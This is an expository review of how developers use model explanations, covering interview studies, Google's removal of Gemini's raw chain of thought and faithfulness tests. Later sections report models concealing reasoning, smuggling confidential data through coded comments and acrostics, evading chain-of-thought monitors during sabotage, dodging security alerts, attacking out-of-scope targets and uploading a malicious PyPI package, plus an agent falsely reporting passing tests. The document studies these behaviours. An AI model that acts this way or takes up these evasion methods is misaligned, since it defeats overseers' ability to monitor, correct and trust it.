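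Some engineers don't use such methods at all. For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product managers on teams that build news recommenders, which choose the articles a reader sees. The interviewees worked at nine news organisations, including the BBC, the *LA Times* and *Der Spiegel*. The researchers asked about a recent case of debugging, how the interviewees tried to understand their models, and whether they had considered explainable AI.

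No organisation reported using explanation algorithms. Engineers mostly debugged by hand, for example by running checks for a few users. In one case, a recommender paired a report about arson attacks at a synagogue with an article about Holocaust Memorial Day, and the editors objected. The engineers already knew that this system matched articles by content, so they would have learned little from a list of influential words. News organisations can handle sensitive topics like this with hand-written rules about what to recommend.

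Still, teams that don't use explanation tools may need them. Several teams lacked the time or the data infrastructure to try anything new, and one had only four data scientists. One interviewee said their team had no method for catching everything that could go wrong, and would be glad to hear of one. When the interviewers brought up explainable AI, many engineers thought first of the notes that Netflix shows its viewers, so some may not have considered tools meant for engineers. One engineer had tried a chatbot for debugging and complained of "so many goose chases".

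### When two methods disagree

An engineer who tries several explanation methods may get conflicting answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) called this the disagreement problem. The data scientists they interviewed and surveyed often settled such conflicts with ad hoc rules of thumb.

Suppose a deployment engineer applies two feature-attribution methods to the coding agent's false test report. One gives the highest score to a line in the prompt that asks for a summary of test results, and the other to a tool's output that happens to contain the word "passed". The first explanation suggests rewriting the prompt, and the second, changing the tool. If the engineer simply trusts the more familiar method, they choose which fix to try first out of habit, and the other explanation adds nothing to the decision.

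The methods can disagree because they measure different things and because users must choose the settings for each one. LIME, for example, alters the input, and the user decides how far the altered versions may stray from the original. Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that nobody has specified what aspect of an explanation this setting is supposed to control. They make the same complaint about sparse autoencoders, whose users must choose how many components may be active at once. In their survey, 24 mentions of feature attribution covered 16 different techniques.

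Testing may not establish whether an explanation method is faithful, because there are several tests and a method can pass some and fail others. Some of Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees wanted standard benchmarks, and some wanted datasets in which people had written the correct explanation for each output. Scoring methods against such datasets would reward plausibility, because people's reasons for an answer may differ from how the model reached it.

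### Explaining a model to somebody else

Technical readers often have to pass an explanation on to others. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed people who worked with machine learning in industry. They found that people in different roles frequently made sense of a model by comparing their understanding of it, partly to build trust in one another.

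In a recent example, three of the news organisations had internal dashboards that helped engineers discuss the recommender with editors. One team used its tools to show editors why an article they expected to do well had not attracted young readers. Another used a dashboard to show that the system was following the organisation's editorial values.

For *Explainable AI* (2023), Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. Some needed to understand a system well enough to explain it to someone else. They wanted to know how it fails and misleads as much as how it works, and they wanted access to people they trusted, such as engineers and vendors. Only about half said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had.

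Explaining a model to end users is harder, because the developer has to guess what they need. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) found that designers of AI products struggled to turn the output of explanation algorithms into something meaningful to people. Girmay and Möhrle (2025), in *Perspectives on Explanation Formats From Two Stakeholder Groups in Germany*, compared such guesses with users' own answers. They described an imaginary program that warns dairy farmers when a cow is at risk of mastitis, an udder disease, and explains the warning in one of four formats. In an earlier study, 14 farmers had rated how understandable each format was and how much they would trust a system that used it. Girmay and Möhrle then asked 13 people from companies that make farming software to predict what farmers would think. The table gives the median ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

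| Format | Understandable: farmers | Understandable: providers' guess | Trust: farmers | Trust: providers' guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written text | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Rules with healthy ranges | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Comparison with the herd | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Changes in one cow over time | 4.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Six of the 13 software providers thought rules would suit farmers best, and two praised rules partly because they are easy to implement. The farmers most liked the chart of changes over time, which the providers had expected them to find hardest to understand. Some providers recommended text because farmers are short of time, but one farmer found the text not detailed enough.

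The farmers gave their favourite format the lowest rating for trust, and Girmay and Möhrle could not explain why. Perhaps farmers wanted the chart so that they could judge the cow themselves rather than rely on the program. The groups are too small to represent either profession, but the mismatch is a reason to be careful with what developers say about end users.

### Checking explanations that a model wrote

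Language models can write fluent explanations, which people then have to check. For *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine people about this work: five research scientists at large technology companies, two doctoral students and two professors. Six had judged AI-written explanations, and three had done similar work with translations or summaries. The interviewers asked them how they judged quality, what made judging it difficult and what a better tool would offer.

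All nine said that automated scoring was becoming popular, often with another language model as the judge. The industry scientists almost always used it, because they needed results quickly and human ratings were rarely feasible. The academics were more willing to collect human ratings. One professor described having people rate a small part of a dataset and comparing their ratings with the automated scores.

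Interviewees also found it hard to tell what a given score meant, and one wanted the scoring system to show how it had arrived at the number. They had too many items to check them all. "In practice, we do not inspect every example," said one, who called the usual sampling unsatisfactory. Others wanted to see the distribution of scores first and then examples from different parts of it, so they could choose where to look.

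The nine interviewees most often wanted to measure whether an explanation was factually correct, but also mentioned relevance, logic and clarity. An explanation can have all these qualities and still be unfaithful. For example, a model might correctly cite a wet road as a sign of rain when it actually based its answer on an umbrella. One interviewee applied the survey's most popular check for explanations, agreement with one's own judgment, to automated scores as well: "if the score is aligned with my judgment, then I trust it."

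### Following what a team of agents did

Developers of AI agents ask for a record of a long sequence of actions, which a score for each word can't provide. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, asked 13 employees of one large technology company what transparency meant to them. All had built a system in which several agents divide up a task and send one another messages, and they used these systems in their own daily work. Eight had technical jobs, and the others were product managers, designers and the like.

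One participant listed the basic questions to answer after a failure: what information the agents fetched and why, how they picked a tool and why, and how they interacted. Another wanted to see the context behind each decision, because that context might contain the error. "I want to know at every moment, what does this agent know," this participant said. Others asked for step-by-step traces so they could jump to the point where things went wrong.

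A log can show which documents an agent had fetched before it chose a tool, but it can't fully explain the choice. The agent may give a reason, but that reason could be as unreliable as its report on the tests. Engineers can check the reason by changing what the agent saw and running the task again.

Developers also need help rerunning part of a task. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) points out that common tools let a developer edit earlier messages in a chat with a single model, but not in a conversation among a team of agents. Fixing one agent can also cause errors in another, so developers have to test the whole team together.

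The catch-22 in Naik and colleagues' title is about timing. One participant argued that companies need transparency before they can rely on these systems in the long run, but that new customers first want proof that the system works. Another said that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. By then it may be too late to explain that failure, if the system kept no log of it.

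Several participants thought that end users needed something different, such as a short summary of what the system does and a clear statement of what it can't do. One thought it was too early to design transparency for end users. These are developers' opinions about other people, like the software providers' guesses about farmers, and need to be checked in the same way.

### Power users of coding agents

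Power users who write software with agents differ over how much they want to understand. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) found that the experienced developers it studied did not "vibe code", which means letting an agent write code without examining it closely. They planned before the agent started, supervised it and checked everything it produced. They considered the agents of 2025 suitable for straightforward, well-described tasks but not for complex ones, and enjoyed using them as long as they stayed in control. People who work like this could use an explanation before the agent acts, while they can still change the plan, and afterwards a record of what it did.

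In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people who had built websites with coding agents explained in writing why they felt they didn't understand the code. Many said the work had taken little thought. Some saw no reason to review the agent's changes because they could preview the website. One rarely reviewed the changes despite believing that this would be "detrimental in the long run". Another wished the agent had taught them where code should go, but most praised its accuracy and speed.

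The difference probably depends largely on the task. A preview quickly and directly shows whether a page looks right, and someone who only needs the page may have little use for an explanation. But professionals have to maintain their software, and a preview won't reveal an untested function that fails a month later. One of the website builders ran into this kind of trouble, and complained that agents changed things in unexpected places and sometimes destroyed working functions.

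### What people can't report about themselves

All these samples are small, and most consist of people with a particular interest in the subject. Dhaini and colleagues wrote to 94 experts, and 14 were interested in an interview. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to answer their survey. Naik and colleagues' participants all worked for one company and had already chosen to build with agents.

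Researchers who study a model's internals are poorly represented. Only four of the 34 survey respondents had used mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computations inside a network. *From Insights to Actions* (2024) surveyed 138 people in language-technology research, who considered interpretability and analysis work important for the field's progress and their own projects. This suggests that they value the research, but it doesn't show which explanations they need. Northeastern University's *Exempt Study Participant Information Sheet* (2025) invited researchers to interviews about their difficulties with mechanistic interpretability, which would address that question more directly.

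People also don't always know what their colleagues do. When Kareem and colleagues asked whether engineers at one news organisation used feature attribution for debugging, a product manager replied that "they probably use everything", but no engineer in the study described using it.

In the survey, 15 of 34 people found explanations significantly helpful, but this result is hard to interpret. Eight of the 34 had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and a convincing but false explanation can feel as helpful as a true one. Kaur, Nori and colleagues found in 2020 that data scientists could be enthusiastic about explanation tools while misunderstanding and misusing them. Even someone who correctly understood a true explanation might have made the same fix without it. To find out, researchers would have to compare people who get the explanation with similar people who work on the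 same problem without it.

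## What developers and power users asked for when model reasoning was hidden

Until May 2025, Google AI Studio, a website for trying out Gemini models and writing prompts for them, displayed each model's raw chain of thought. Many developers used this explanation in their daily work. On the day of its I/O conference that month, Google replaced the raw text with thought summaries. Nobody measured developers' work before and after, so we can't tell from the change how much the raw text had helped. But people responded by explaining, often in detail, how they had been using it.

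That day Ji_LingXuan started a thread called *Massive Regression* on Google's developer forum. The opening post got 107 likes, and the thread had reached post number 96 by 31 May, when John_Yiu replied.

### What people had used the raw text for

Many users had read the chain of thought to check whether Gemini understood their request. The model often began by breaking the prompt into goals, so a misreading could show up within a paragraph, and the user could correct it in the next attempt. Others used the text to check that the model was following their custom instructions. One of them cancelled a subscription because the reasoning was hidden.

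One person in *Massive Regression* had "extremely often" found the model's reasoning making assumptions that the prompt should have ruled out, including when the user had forgotten to supply crucial context. The final answer often gave no sign of these assumptions. Another had noticed from the reasoning that Gemini had failed to process a document, although the answer implied that it had read it. A third said the reasoning text had helped enormously in tuning agents.

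Several people valued the chain of thought because it was blunter than the answer. Gemini's reasoning might include a judgment that the user was wrong and a plan to stay polite, but the reply would be full of praise, so someone who read only the reply would miss the criticism.

Most of these uses led straight to an action, such as rewording the prompt, supplying the missing context or uploading the document again.

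### Why summaries were a poor substitute

One developer in the thread described prompt writing as a loop of entering a prompt, observing what the model does and refining the instructions. The developer argued that with a reasoning model, much of what needs observing is in the reasoning, and that a summary leaves out the small changes a new wording produces.

Many summaries contained little more than an announcement that work was under way. Users quoted lines such as "I'm now analyzing the user's request", and one said the same paragraph often appeared two or three times in a row. From a line like that, the reader can learn which stage the model has reached but not how it has interpreted the task. If the coding agent's summary read "reviewing the test results", the user wouldn't know whether the agent had run the tests or was relying on an earlier session.

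One user called the reasoning summaries "often just plain wrong" and blamed the smaller model that supposedly wrote them. This claim is hard to assess because the user could no longer see the raw reasoning. A summary that conflicts with the answer may be wrong, or it may accurately describe reasoning that the answer did not follow.

### What Google replied

Google first responded by asking users to describe their "use cases for raw thoughts", which annoyed people who thought it should have asked before removing them. Google staff later conceded that the summaries lacked the depth needed for debugging prompts and checking Gemini's assumptions. A product manager for the Gemini API, which lets other software use the models, promised early notice of future changes. The manager also asked for help getting the summaries to the right level of detail, but did not promise to bring back the raw text.

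Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, gave the fullest answer around the end of May. Kilpatrick called the value of raw thoughts "clear" and said that restoring them in AI Studio was "something we can explore". The API had not returned raw thoughts for months, so developers who used it gained summaries without losing anything. Very few people read the thoughts in the consumer Gemini app, and Kilpatrick considered summaries an improvement there. Kilpatrick also expected that raw thoughts might become essential as models did more of their work, including using tools, while reasoning.

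Kilpatrick said that when Google removed the raw text from the API, it kept the text in AI Studio because developers needed it. One user asked why Google would remove it now. Kilpatrick's reply had given no reason, and the product manager had mentioned only "pros and cons". Some users were content for the consumer app to show summaries if AI Studio and the API offered the raw text. Many just wanted a setting to control this.

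### Why a company might hide the reasoning

Forum users guessed that Google was worried about competitors. Subbarao Kambhampati, a professor at Arizona State University, told the technology news site VentureBeat that raw reasoning is valuable for distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic has since openly given this reason for its own restrictions. In *Preserved thinking*, it describes distillation campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts and warns that the copied models can gain capabilities without the original's safeguards.

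Preventing copying conflicts with what developers want, because reasoning text detailed enough to debug with is also useful to copy. Users suggested showing the raw text only in AI Studio, allowing a few raw requests a day through the API, or checking customers' identities. Such limits make sense because debugging a handful of failures takes far less text than copying does. But someone with thousands of fake accounts could get around a daily limit, so protection would depend mostly on the identity check. OpenAI already requires some organisations to verify themselves before they can see reasoning summaries from its latest models. A stricter check might be enough for raw text, though a determined competitor could still try to pass it.

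Protection against distillation also affects developers who never read the reasoning. On Anthropic's newest models, software gets an error if it edits earlier messages or changes the tools partway through a conversation, unless the developer lets the interface drop the affected reasoning. One power user in the Gemini thread made edits like these, deleting obsolete messages and failed attempts to keep the model focused on what was still relevant. Anthropic accepts that such editing has legitimate uses and offers other ways to do some of it.

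A second reason is that the raw text may be unsafe to show. OpenAI publishes the weights of its gpt-oss models, so anyone who runs them can read their chains of thought. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025), OpenAI advises developers not to show this text to end users, because it may contain harmful content or reveal the developer's instructions. Revealing the instructions is not a problem when the reader wrote them. Harmful content is a more serious concern, since the reasoning might include dangerous details that the model left out of its answer. But Anthropic's interface can already mark passages of reasoning as withheld for safety, so a company could in principle hide those and show the rest.

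The raw reasoning can also be very hard to read. Kambhampati said that DeepSeek R1, a model that shows its reasoning, produced 30 pages of "pseudo-English" while solving a simple planning problem. This is a good reason to show most people something shorter by default, but developers who want the long version can choose it in a setting. Speed is another reason to omit the reasoning by default. Anthropic says that leaving it out lets the answer start sooner, which matters in a finished product but much less to someone investigating a fault.

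Kambhampati also doubts that raw reasoning reliably shows how a model reached its answer. Only experiments on the models can settle that question. If he is right, developers lost less than they thought when the reasoning was hidden. That wouldn't make summaries a better choice, because a summary of unfaithful reasoning is also unfaithful and may add mistakes. Of these reasons, only the risk of copying is a strong one for withholding the raw text from developers altogether.

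### What the companies show in late 2026

The table covers the interfaces that developers use to build on each company's models. It draws on OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, Anthropic's *Thinking* and Google's *Gemini thinking*.

| Company and example of a current model | Reasoning text by default | Reasoning text on request | Raw reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | None | A summary; the organisation may have to verify itself first | Not available |
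| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | None | A summary written by a different model, or short progress notes alone | Not available |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | None | A summary, which may be empty | No option for it |

All three companies can return the reasoning in encrypted form. The developer can't read it, but their software sends it back with the next request so that the model can continue where it left off.

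Developers still pay for the reasoning they can't see. They get a count of the tokens, the small units of text by which companies charge, but can't check it against the hidden text. A user in the Gemini thread raised this problem on the first day. Anthropic tells developers that the number of tokens on the bill won't match the number they see.

Claude Opus 4.6 and its predecessors offer more than newer Claude models do. They return a summary of their reasoning by default, and its first few lines are more detailed. Anthropic calls this detail "particularly helpful for prompt engineering purposes", and Google's users made much the same point. Developers can't reliably get around the restriction on newer Claude models by asking them to write out their reasoning in the answer, because the models may refuse.

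Even developers who ask for summaries don't always get them. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, users of OpenAI's o3 complained that summaries were missing. A reply confirmed that this was expected in some cases, particularly when the request included tools, and said that OpenAI planned to improve it. Developers of agents would have been badly affected, since agents depend on tools. It can also be unclear whether a display shows the full reasoning or a summary. Google Cloud's *Thinking* says that Agent Studio shows "the full thinking process", but further down the page it describes the same display as a summary.

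A developer who needs raw reasoning can switch to a model with published weights, such as gpt-oss or DeepSeek R1. Several people in the Gemini thread were considering a similar switch. But reading another model's reasoning won't explain why Gemini made a mistake, so switching helps only if the developer can use the other model for the job.

### A record of actions and an account of reasons

In February 2026, developers had a similar dispute with Anthropic over a display that contained no reasoning. Claude Code used to name each file as it read it. After an update, it showed lines such as "Read 3 files" and hid the names until the user pressed a key combination. The Register reported the reaction in *Anthropic tries to hide Claude's AI actions. Devs hate it*. Developers wanted the names for security checks, for reviewing past sessions, and for spotting a mistake before the agent wasted more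 tokens on it. Anthropic's lead for Claude Code defended the change, saying it simplified the display so that users could concentrate on edits and command output.

On Hacker News, bcherny, a member of the Claude Code team, invited more feedback and explained that the full file paths were still available in a "verbose" mode. One user there said they had often seen from the file names that Claude was missing something, and had interrupted to supply it. In beardyw's thread about the Register report, another user wanted to know when the agent was about to change files it should leave alone.

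These users asked for a record of which files the agent read, which commands it ran and what it changed. The users in the Gemini thread mostly wanted an explanation of why the model did something. The agent's harness can supply the record, but the explanation usually comes from the model and is harder to check.

Some people in the Gemini thread were using the chain of thought as a makeshift record of what the model had done. A log from the software that supplies documents would be better evidence that a model opened one than a sentence in its reasoning. But a log is less useful for catching a misunderstanding early. If a user asks an agent to "clean up" the tests and the agent takes this to mean deleting them, the log will show the deletion only after it happens, while the reasoning might reveal the misreading beforehand.

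A record of an agent's actions can also give clues to the reasons for them. When an agent starts reading an entire codebase to fix a spelling mistake, the user can guess, without seeing its reasoning, that it has misunderstood the task. This is partly why the file names mattered so much to users who could not see the full chain of thought.

Anthropic now offers developers a display between the two. Some Claude models write progress notes between their actions, and developers can choose to receive these notes while the reasoning stays hidden. In Anthropic's example, the model says in the note that it has confirmed why a login fails and will edit auth.py. The request to edit auth.py follows as a separate item that names the tool and the file. The request is part of the record, while the note is only the model's report of its work, which the developer receives as a summary. Anyone can see that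 the announced edit matches the request. To see whether the model confirmed why the login fails, they would have to look at its earlier actions and their results, because the coding agent that claimed its tests had passed could have written an equally confident note.

Developers don't always know that they are reading a summary. In *Fable 5 as an agent* (2026), users of Claude Fable 5 complained that they could receive rewritten versions of its remarks between actions, and that Anthropic's documentation did not mention this. The post *Claude Code's "extended thinking" is a summary* (2026) warned people to understand that they are reading a summary before promising anyone an audit trail. The warning is fair for audits of why an agent acted, but a complete log of commands and file changes could still support an audit of what it did.

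### What the complaints can show

Complaints like these are good evidence of how people use explanations in real work. The users in the Gemini thread described particular decisions that the text had helped them make, such as which assumption to correct, whereas people in interviews often speak more generally about what they would like.

These complaints are poor evidence of how many people have the same needs, because satisfied users had little reason to post in a thread called *Massive Regression*. One user could not find any developer who liked the summaries, but had looked mainly at this thread and at replies to Kilpatrick on social media. Kilpatrick gave no exact figure for how many people read the thoughts in the consumer app, and no figure at all for AI Studio, where it would have been more relevant. The concern seems to extend beyond forums. Developers at Anthropic's London workshops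 in May 2026 were uneasy that Claude Code no longer displayed text about its reasoning, according to *Anthropic developers grow uneasy over Claude Code autonomy and hidden chain-of-thought reasoning* (Shopifreaks, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. However, developers inside Anthropic liked the quieter display of file names, according to The Register's report.

Users can also be wrong about the cause of a problem. Several believed that the summaries had made Gemini's answers worse. Kilpatrick replied that the model still reasoned in full and that the system produced the summary afterwards. Google had also recently released a new version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Kilpatrick acknowledged many reports that this version was worse at certain tasks. Users who noticed both changes at about the same time could easily have blamed the wrong one.

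The complaints also don't prove that the hidden text was faithful. Users could not have established that by reading it, though one said that it showed what the model "truly thinks". Even text that isn't faithful can suggest a fix worth trying. For example, a user who sees in the reasoning that Gemini has misread a date can correct the prompt and check whether the answer improves. But a user who reads that the model is following every instruction may stop checking, and would be badly misled if the text was false.

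## Whether explanations match the model: tests by intervention

Gemini's users could not tell from reading its reasoning whether that reasoning was faithful, so researchers test explanations by experiment. If an explanation correctly identifies the cause of an output, changing that cause should change the output as predicted. The cause may be a line in the prompt, a hint the model relied on, or a component inside the network.

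A good test also checks that unrelated behaviour stays the same. Deleting half the prompt might stop a coding agent from falsely reporting that its tests passed, but it might also stop the agent from fixing the bug. The engineer would then not have learned why the agent made the false report.

### Removing the words an explanation cites

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures for explanations that pick out part of an input, as feature attribution does:

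comprehensiveness = P(answer | full input) − P(answer | input without the cited parts)

sufficiency = P(answer | full input) − P(answer | cited parts alone)

High comprehensiveness means the model's answer depended on the cited parts. On the second measure, lower scores are better, and a score near zero means the cited parts were enough to produce the answer.

These measures can help an engineer when one attribution method traces the false test report to a line in the prompt and another traces it to a tool's output. Suppose the agent writes "all tests pass" with probability 0.90 when given the full input.

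| Cited part | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line asking for a summary | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Tool output containing "passed" | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Given these numbers, the engineer should rewrite the line in the prompt. An engineer who can't see the model's probabilities can estimate them by running the agent repeatedly. With 50 runs of each version, a fall from 90% to 30% would be obvious, but a fall from 90% to 85% would be smaller than the typical random error of about 7 points.

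The scores can mislead. An explanation that cites the entire prompt gets a perfect sufficiency score without showing the engineer which part mattered, so comparisons are fair only between explanations of similar length. Redundancy can also make lines that matter seem irrelevant. If two lines both ask for test results, removing either one may change nothing, even though removing both would stop the agent from making false reports.

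A prompt with pieces missing may also be unlike anything in the training data, so the gaps themselves may change the output. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) dealt with this in image models by removing the pixels that attribution methods ranked as important and then retraining the model on the damaged images. Several popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random. But retraining produces a new model, which may work differently from the one the developer wanted to understand.

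### The hint test

Researchers can test a chain of thought by editing it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the final answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on the part they changed. Models' dependence on their reasoning varied greatly between tasks, and on most tasks larger models depended on it less.

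The hint test checks whether a model's reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and gets C, say, then asks again with a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours A. If the model now chooses A, the hint probably changed its answer, and the researcher checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. The score is the share of switched answers where the model acknowledged using the hint.

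Some answers would have switched by chance. Suppose a question has four options, and in 100 trials the model switches to the hinted answer 30 times and to the two remaining options 6 times, or about 3 times each. Chance would then explain about 3 of the 30 switches to the hinted answer, leaving 27. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 9 of the 30, the score is 9 out of 27, or 33%.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) used an early form of this test on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. One version reordered the options in the worked examples so that the correct answer was always A. The models then favoured A on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it. The paper reviewed 426 explanations that supported biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

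Those models lacked the later training that teaches reasoning models to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) reports a repeat of the test on two models that had this training. Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In one kind, the model was told that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Claude acknowledged using this hint in 41% of cases and R1 in 19%, so the reasoning often omitted what a developer would most want to know.

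Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings where choosing a hinted wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. A developer who relied on the chain of thought to find out what the models had learned would have missed the exploit.

At these rates, a developer can conclude little when the reasoning doesn't mention a suspected cause. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a hint influenced the answer. If the model acknowledges such hints a quarter of the time and never mentions one it didn't use, the lack of a mention lowers the probability only to 43%. An acknowledgement is much stronger evidence, and usually gives the developer something specific to remove and test.

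The hint test may make reasoning look less informative than it is in harder tasks, because a model can copy a hinted answer without reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the test with more complicated hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When the model had to reason to use the hint, its chain of thought almost always revealed that it had used it.

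### What a monitor can learn from the reasoning

Many safety researchers now measure monitorability, which is how well a monitor, usually another language model, can infer a particular fact about a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. A chain of thought can omit many influences on the model's behaviour and still reveal a plan to cheat. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and other organisations, recommended investing in monitoring chains of thought, but warned that this monitoring misses some misbehaviour and that changes in how companies build models could make it less effective.

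*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025) introduced three kinds of test. Intervention tests, which include the hint test, change something in the model's situation and check whether the monitor can detect the effect. Process tests use problems with few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem, and check whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took. Outcome tests check the monitor's answers about something researchers can verify separately, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

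Each score multiplies the share of positive cases the monitor detects by the share of negative cases it correctly clears. A monitor that detects 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every case as cheating scores zero because it clears no honest work.

A flawed test can also produce a low score. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability is still an open problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that outcome tests often depend on unreliable labels, because it can be hard to tell from a model's actions whether it did what the test is checking for. OpenAI had this problem in a test of whether its models asked for permission before certain actions. When its researchers reviewed GPT-6 Astra's apparent failures, they found that most were disagreements between the monitor and the grader, and that the model had not hidden its reasoning.

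### What GPT-6 Astra leaves out

Even allowing for such errors, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial decline in how informative the chain of thought is to a monitor. Astra's is less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths. Astra more often writes very little before it answers, sometimes nothing, and much of the gap closes when it writes more.

Some of the gap remains even then. In a test called Health Queries: Patient Opinion, OpenAI changed something in the situation and Astra's answers shifted, but its chain of thought presented each answer as an independent conclusion. But Astra's final answers mentioned the change more often than Sol's did. A developer who read only the chain of thought would have missed evidence in the answer.

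When the monitor saw only actions and final outputs, it did better with Astra than with Sol. This was partly because Astra's answers were more open but also, less reassuringly, because Astra was worse at concealment. In one test, both models smuggled out confidential figures. Astra was easier to catch because it usually put the figures in conspicuous coded comments, while Sol often used subtle methods such as acrostics.

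OpenAI also tested whether models can control what appears in their reasoning when asked to follow instructions such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain words. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

In one example, the researchers asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the models to think about something else. Astra answered correctly, but its chain of thought described sunlight on a desk and a ceramic mug and explained nothing about the answer. However, the question only required recall, and OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning it needs for a harder problem inside unrelated text.

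Astra can do more without writing its reasoning down. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that the tasks it can manage this way may have become about ten times longer, measured by the time a person would need. OpenAI does not yet know why Astra controls its reasoning so well. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought during training, and it rules out a change in the network's architecture as the cause.

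Developers can recover some of the missing information. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, although it cost more to run. The paper also found that asking a model follow-up questions and giving the monitor the reasoning behind its replies improved detection. Training the reasoning directly is riskier. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that rewarding good reasoning steps might make models safer but also make their reasoning harder to monitor.

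For many failures, it is safer to monitor a model's actions as well as its chain of thought. OpenAI instructed its models to sabotage a copy of the company's systems while doing an ordinary coding task. Astra was much better than Sol at evading a monitor that read only the chain of thought. Evasion almost never succeeded against a specialised monitor that could read everything the model did and was tuned to miss as little as possible. OpenAI's production monitoring system was less reliable, and Astra sometimes avoided triggering the top-priority alert that pages the security team.

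Outside developers, who see at most a summary of the model's reasoning, can run a hint test on that summary. But if the summary omits the hint, they can't tell whether the hint was missing from the reasoning or the summariser left it out.

### Reasoning that mentions the right thing

Sometimes a model's chain of thought contains the relevant consideration, but the model acts against it. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult security exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been switched on by accident. In runs chosen because they were more likely to go wrong, Astra always considered what was in scope, but then often attacked simulated targets that were out of scope.

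Changing the instructions was more informative. Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The ambiguity was evidently an important cause of the attacks, and a deployment engineer can remove it by rewriting a sentence.

The institute has not yet settled how much Astra's behaviour depended on a different belief, that its environment might be simulated. Astra often wrote this, and the environment was in fact simulated. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes it is in a simulation, the results are weaker evidence about how it would behave on real systems.

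Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* describes how Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. The model repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. These statements may accurately report a mistaken belief, or they may be an excuse for something the model was going to do anyway. A developer who gives the model clearer evidence that it is on the real internet will fix the problem only in the first case.

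An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, also sometimes acted differently from its reasoning. Anthropic started it partway through tasks in which it had already taken small steps to compromise research. According to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, the later of two versions continued the attempt in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. When it continued, it was much more likely than earlier models to produce outputs that did not match its chain of thought.

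Anthropic examines the internals of the current Claude Mythos 5.2 to look for influences that its chain of thought never mentions. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores whether the model recognised a test and let that affect a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

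But the judge's score is an interpretation of what the tools show. cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. Researchers could estimate this by intervening to suppress the internal signs of awareness, running the same audits again, and counting how often the model behaved differently.

### Two components for "green"

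Interventions on a model's internal components have shown how misleading their labels can be. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe preliminary experiments with a method that, like the related sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's computation into components. Researchers usually label a component from the texts that activate it most and the words it directly makes more likely.

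The researchers asked Claude what colour grass is. Two components became active at the same word in the prompt. Both usually responded to green in passages about code, and both made words for green more likely. On that evidence, either could have caused the answer "Green".

When the researchers suppressed one component, Feature A, Claude's answer stayed the same. When they suppressed another, Feature B, Claude answered "Red". They then found that Feature A mostly influenced later components for writing colours as numerical codes in software, while Feature B influenced components for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green".

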